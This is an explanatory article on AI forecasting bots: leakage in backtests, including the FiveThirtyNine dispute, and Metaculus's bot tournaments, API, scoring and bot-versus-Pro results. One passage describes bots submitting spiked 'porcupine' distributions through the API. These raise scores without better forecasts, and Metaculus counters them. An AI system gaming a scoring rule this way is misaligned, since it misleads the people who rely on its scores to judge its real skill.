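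Users also choose what to ask, and they ask about what is in the news. In Autocast, the share of questions on social topics rose from 12.6% in the training set to 28.2% in the later test set, possibly because of COVID-19. Metaculus's AI categories mix technical milestones with company funding, export bans and the popularity of research fields. Metaculus warns that a good record across all of these doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular one.

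### Backtests and leakage

A backtest tests a forecasting system on questions whose outcomes are already known. It is fast because nobody has to wait for the answers. Its main weakness is leakage, which happens when information about the outcome reaches the system before it makes its forecast. The answer may be in a language model's training data, or the model may find it in a news search.

Spiro ran into the first problem by giving recent models questions from as far back as 2019. If all three models put more than 95% on the correct answer, Spiro flagged the question as probably leaked, which removed 27.1% of the sample. The models' Brier scores then rose to between 0.212 and 0.248. Scores were bound to worsen because the filter removes only questions that the models got right. It also removes easy questions that hadn't leaked, and keeps leaked ones if any model put 95% or less on the correct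 answer.

The best-known dispute over leakage began in September 2024, when *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) announced a bot called FiveThirtyNine. The bot used GPT-4o to search for news, weigh the arguments and give a probability. On 177 Metaculus questions, its accuracy was 87.7% (±1.4 points), compared with 87.0% for the crowd. Its Brier score was 0.0934, and the crowd's was 0.0952.

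The bot's advantage in Brier score depended on an adjustment called Platt scaling, which stretches or shifts probabilities to correct a forecaster's habitual over- or underconfidence:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

For example, with *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0, a forecast of 80% becomes 89%. The researchers adjusted the bot's forecasts this way but not the crowd's. Without the adjustment, the bot scored 0.0999 and lost to the crowd.

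Danny Halawi, a lead author of the 2024 study, then ran the bot's code on 324 other questions, all opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141, according to the discussion under the LessWrong copy of the announcement, *AI forecasting bots incoming*. The bot's score is about halfway between the crowd's and the score for always answering 50%.

Halawi also found a possible leak. Phan and colleagues had assumed that GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff was October 2023, but the model could report that Mike Johnson had become speaker of the US House of Representatives, which happened late that month. The Metaculus data included a question about this event.

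Another worry was that news searches could leak information from after the cut-off date. The announcement had used a possible Israeli attack on Iran before May 2024 as an example. One commenter searched Google for this topic with a cut-off of 1 October 2023, and the top result was an article dated August 2022 that contained updates from April 2024. The commenter later saw that the bot's code checked for tags showing when an article was last updated, so it may have excluded this article. Even with a perfect date filter, search rankings could leak information, because articles that turned out to be right may attract more readers afterwards and rise in the results.

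Phan and colleagues had tried to prevent leakage by restricting the bot to articles from before a certain date. They also used "superhuman" in a modest sense, to mean around as accurate as a crowd, which usually beats individual people. They acknowledged that the bot did poorly on very recent events and on questions about to resolve.

Nobody has shown how much leakage affected the original result, and one commenter also wanted an independent check of Halawi's re-test. Still, the claim of crowd-level accuracy looks wrong, because the original lead was tiny and depended on a one-sided adjustment, while the loss on newer questions was large.

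FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* criticised four papers, including one by Halawi and colleagues, for overselling their AI forecasting results. FutureSearch sells AI forecasting and acknowledged that simple bots with superhuman skill would make much of its work obsolete.

Backtests can still be useful if researchers are strict about dates. Halawi and colleagues tested their system only on questions that opened after 1 June 2023, later than its models' stated training cut-offs, and discarded any that were open across that date. They also asked the system's two models about 20 major events from the following months, and neither could answer correctly. The system came close to the crowd's accuracy but didn't beat it. Zou and colleagues addressed the search problem with a fixed archive of dated news, but this doesn't help if the answers were already in the model's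 training data.

Strict date cutoffs matter most when someone wants to claim that a model forecasts better than people. For choosing between two versions of the same bot, a small leak of later information may do little harm if it helps both equally, but a leak through search will favour the version that searches more.

The only complete protection is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains that ForecastBench does this with a new round of questions every two weeks, some of them from Metaculus. During the 2024 dispute, a member of the Metaculus team suggested the same approach to Dan Hendrycks, one of FiveThirtyNine's creators, inviting him to enter a bot in the company's live tournaments and offering to pay for the model's API credits.

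## How do bots use the API in Metaculus's tournaments, and how well do they forecast?

Metaculus has run bot-only tournaments since July 2024, and the bots submit all their forecasts through the API. For the first year, Metaculus's best human forecasters beat the best bots, usually by a clear margin. The gap shrank to about one point per question in spring 2026 and to a quarter of a point in summer, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

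### The tournaments

The series began with four quarterly contests, each with $30,000 in prizes and 250 to 500 questions, according to Metaculus' *Announcing the AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*. All the questions were binary until early 2025, when Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions, according to Wilson and Bash, who ran its analysis of that quarter.

The tournaments are now part of FutureEval, Metaculus's programme for measuring AI forecasting. The main one runs three times a year, starting in January, May and September, with $50,000 in prizes and 300 to 500 questions per season. A smaller contest, MiniBench, starts a new round every two weeks, with $1,000 in prizes and about 60 questions. Software writes and resolves the MiniBench questions from public data such as stock prices and Google Trends. Metaculus expects this to make the results a little noisier, but bot builders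 get feedback within weeks instead of months.

In 2024, questions stayed open for 24 hours. By spring 2026, a new one opened every two hours, day and night, and closed after 90 minutes. Only the forecast that stands at closing time counts, so a bot needs to make only one forecast per question.

In 2024, Metaculus hid the community prediction on open tournament questions. But many of those questions also appeared elsewhere on the site, and bots were allowed to use any public forecast, including those on Metaculus, so a bot could look for the community prediction on the original question. In spring 2026, at least one entrant blended community predictions into its forecasts.

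Live questions avoid the leakage that undermines many backtests, since nobody knows the outcomes yet. A developer's own opinion could still influence the forecasts, so the rules forbid any "human in the loop". Developers may improve their bots during a season and test them on closed questions, but they may not look at a bot's forecast on an open question and then change the bot.

The price is a long wait. The spring 2026 season ended in mid-April, and Metaculus published its analysis in September.

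### A bot's run

A developer creates a bot account from the settings page, copies its token, and usually starts from Metaculus's template. According to Metaculus, donations from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cover the cost of the language models in the seasonal tournament.

The program then needs to check for open questions on a schedule. Hourly checks will catch every 90-minute window, but checks every two hours could all land in the half-hour gaps between questions. Each check requests the tournament's open posts, using `not_forecaster_id` to skip the ones the bot has already answered.

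Metaculus's own entries, the Metac Bots, carry out the rest of the process in its simplest form. One question in spring 2026 was "Will Anthropic be a designated supply chain risk on May 1, 2026?", which resolved Yes. For a question like this, the bot searches for recent news, typically with the AskNews service. It puts the results into a prompt of about 30 lines, along with the question, the resolution criteria and today's date. As instructed in the prompt, the model writes down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to No and one that leads to Yes. Its response ends with a line such as "Probability: 62%", and the program extracts the number.

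The bot does this five times and combines the answers. If it takes the median, answers of 55%, 60%, 62%, 70% and 90% give a forecast of 62%, and the outlying 90% doesn't skew the result.

Finally, the bot sends the forecast and posts the model's reasoning in a required comment. In 2024, bots posted these comments as private notes, which Metaculus made public after each question closed. According to Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*, developers in spring 2026 also had to be willing to share their code or a description of how the bot worked, and to let someone from Metaculus inspect the code.

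Stronger bots do much more research. GreeneiBot2, the winner in spring 2026, runs several search services in parallel and takes screenshots of the web pages that will be used to resolve the question. It also checks its forecasts against Metaculus's format rules before submitting them. Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results* includes this description, which comes from the developer, but doesn't attribute the bot's win to any part of it.

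### Scores and expensive mistakes

Metaculus ranks the bots by peer score, which compares the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome with the probabilities everyone else gave it:

$$\text{peer score} = 100 \times \ln\left(\frac{\text{forecaster's probability}}{\text{geometric mean of the others' probabilities}}\right)$$

A score of zero is average, and higher is better. The tournaments use the "spot" version of the score, which counts only the forecasts in place when the question closes. A bot's rank depends on the sum of its scores over all questions.

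Because a bot's scores are summed across questions, reliability matters a lot. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that nostreambot, a leading open-source bot, lost about 150 points by missing ten questions. That is 15 points per question, about what a top bot typically scores on one, as the top ten in spring 2026 averaged between 13 and 19. The bot also lost 80 points on a single question because of a bug that mixed up units.

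Developers describe other failures in Metaculus' *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers*. One developer lost 90 points because the bot was not told to follow the Metaculus convention of assuming that the event in the question has not happened yet. Without that instruction, a bot can find an old article about a similar event, treat the question as already settled, and answer with near certainty. Another developer's worst score came from a "before this date" question that the bot did not treat as being about the future. A third developer's biggest source of errors was parser failures, in which the program could not extract the forecast from the model's answer.

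A bot can also fail silently. One developer added an expensive model that used up the day's budget in about four questions, after which the bot answered 50% to everything. Metaculus had no reason to reject these forecasts, since 50% is a valid answer, but it can be much worse than no answer. If the other bots forecast 90% and the event happens, a forecast of 50% scores 100 × ln(0.5/0.9), or about −59, while a missed question adds nothing to the total. The same developer found that about two thirds of the bot's spending had gone on practice questions that didn't count.

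The API also rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the question's range, so a bot that submits one misses the question instead of receiving a very bad score.

The API can also give bots an unfair advantage. For example, if Metaculus treats a question about how many aircraft Airbus will deliver in a month as continuous, a bot can submit a cumulative distribution function (CDF) that puts spikes of probability at whole numbers and none in between. This raises the bot's score even though it has no better idea of the answer. People using the website's controls can't practically do this. Metaculus calls such a forecast a "porcupine distribution" and converts these questions to the discrete type when it notices them.

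### Bots against Pros

Metaculus compares the bots with Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for strong records and clear explanations. In spring 2026, ten Pros forecast 99 of the 297 scored questions. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had only the last 90 minutes of that period and could not see the Pros' forecasts.

Metaculus picks the ten bots for the team that competes against the Pros by ranking bots only on questions the Pros did not forecast. The best performers on any set of questions are partly lucky, so choosing and testing the bots on the same questions would inflate the bot team's score. Each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts on binary questions, a rescaled median on multiple-choice questions, and an average of the members' distributions on numeric questions.

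The head-to-head score is a peer score with only two participants. For a binary question that resolves Yes, it is

$$100 \times \ln\left(\frac{\text{bot team's probability}}{\text{Pro team's probability}}\right)$$

If the bots forecast 80%, the Pros forecast 90%, and the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.8/0.9), or about −11.8. If it doesn't happen, the bots score 100 × ln(0.2/0.1), or about +69.3. The more cautious team can thus lose most questions and still do well overall. Similarly, in spring 2026 the Pros had the better forecast on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger.

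| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Its interval in the table is estimated from the p-value, 0.935. The selection method was different in 2024, and in the last quarter of that year the bot "team" was a single bot. Fall 2025 had no comparison with Pros.

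A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82% as much probability as the Pros did, and a score of −1.25 means they typically gave it almost 99% as much.

The intervals for Q2 2025 and spring 2026 don't come close to overlapping, so the bots almost certainly gained on the Pros. Whether they have caught up is much less clear. A p-value of 0.935 means that if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. The result is compatible with equal skill, but also with a lead of several points for either side. The change from spring to summer isn't evidence of further progress either (p = 0.784).

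In Q4 2024 the Pros' lead was also not statistically significant (p = 0.079), and Metaculus announced in a post that bots were closing the gap. A reader objected in the comments that a study with only one question could have produced the same non-significant result. The Pros then won the next two quarters by roughly twice that margin. The spring 2026 result is far stronger evidence of a small gap because its narrow interval makes a Pro lead of more than about five points unlikely.

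The best individual Pros are still ahead of the bots. When Metaculus ranked people and bots together on the shared questions, Pros took nine of the top ten places in spring. In summer, they took six of the top ten, including the top four. These rankings are less reliable than the team comparison because luck is more likely to put someone in the wrong place when there are more competitors.

In spring, bots trailed by 2.5 points on binary questions and 5.0 on multiple-choice questions, but led by 3.5 on numeric questions. There were only 27 numeric questions and nine multiple-choice ones, so the pattern may not last.

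These results were ahead of Metaculus's own projection. In May 2026, Metaculus extrapolated linearly from the scores on its model leaderboard, where it runs major AI models with a fixed prompt, and projected that the models would beat the Pros around June 2027. The spring tournament had already closed, and Metaculus had the forecasts that brought the bot team within 1.25 points of the Pros. The projection missed partly because it covered simple bots with a single prompt, while most of the team's bots were more elaborate.

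### The Metaculus Cup

Bots can also enter the Metaculus Cup, the site's most popular tournament for people, though they can't win its prizes. Metaculus's own simple bots came 37th of 551 in summer 2025 and 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026.

More elaborate systems have done better. A bot from the forecasting company Preseen came third in spring, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). On 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, a bot called laertes was first, a person was second, and bots held five of the top ten places.

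De Neufville, who works with Preseen, calls these "exhibition results" and doesn't think they prove that AI forecasters equal people. The Cup is a looser test than the match against the Pros. Metaculus averages Cup scores over a question's lifetime, which favours forecasters who update quickly, and bots can check the news at any hour. Its general competition rules also let people use AI tools, so some of the bots' human competitors probably used a language model.

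### What separates good bots from weak ones?

The best evidence on the choice of language model comes from the Metac Bots, because Metaculus gives them all the same prompt and changes the model. In spring 2026, GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 against the other Metac Bots at high reasoning effort and 4.6 at the standard setting. Metaculus tested eight such pairs across several companies' models, and the version that reasoned more scored higher in all of them. The top model's lead over the models just below it was too small to call it the best.

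A good model used to be nearly enough for a bot to place near the top of a tournament. The best Metac Bot came second of 96 in the Q2 2025 tournament, but the best one in spring 2026 came 18th of 173. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey*, which covers 39 developers from fall 2025, the scaffolding around the model (the code that handles research, repeated forecasts and checks) made more of a difference once most developers were using the strongest models.

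It is less clear which parts of the scaffolding help. Metaculus asks developers how they built their bots and compares the answers with their scores. Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* has the spring 2026 results, based on up to 42 bots that forecast at least 100 questions. Several of the strongest correlations from fall had faded or disappeared:

| Practice | Correlation, fall 2025 | Correlation, spring 2026 |
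|---|---:|---:|
| Using more research sources | +0.42 | +0.19 |
| Capping extreme forecasts | +0.48 (prize winners only) | −0.03 |
| Calculating base rates explicitly | +0.38 (prize winners only) | +0.02 |
| Spending more time on development | +0.08 | +0.32 |

The strongest correlation in spring was with using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast (+0.42), followed by checking similar questions or prediction markets (+0.34) and scraping web pages (+0.33). But Metaculus tested 33 features, so one or two would normally reach p < 0.05 by chance. Four did, but none remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

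Even a real correlation might not mean that the practice improves forecasts. Developers who pay for GPT-5.4 may also be more likely to fix their bugs. Web scraping is a plausible cause of better forecasts, since many developers said that finding and interpreting information limits their bots' accuracy, and one blamed a lot of mistakes on missing the latest figure. The choice of search company seems to matter little. Metaculus ran eleven bots with the same model and different search set-ups, and none was clearly the most accurate.

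The surveys are hard to interpret, for example on whether combining several forecasts helps. In fall 2025, 86% of the prize winners combined forecasts. In spring, bots that did so scored slightly worse (−0.19), but the difference could easily be chance. Yet when Metaculus combined the forecasts of different bots, teams of two to ten trailed the Pros by about 2 points, compared with 4.5 for the top bot alone. Adding weak bots undid the benefit, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the Pros.

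Adding features can also make a bot perform worse. One developer came 20th in fall with a fairly simple bot, then added more searches, crowd forecasts, a formula that pushed probabilities towards 0 or 100%, and a rule against forecasting when the bot's research found little. In spring the bot fell to about 63rd. The developer had made all the changes at once and could not tell which one caused the drop, but suspected that the rule against forecasting had made the bot miss questions.
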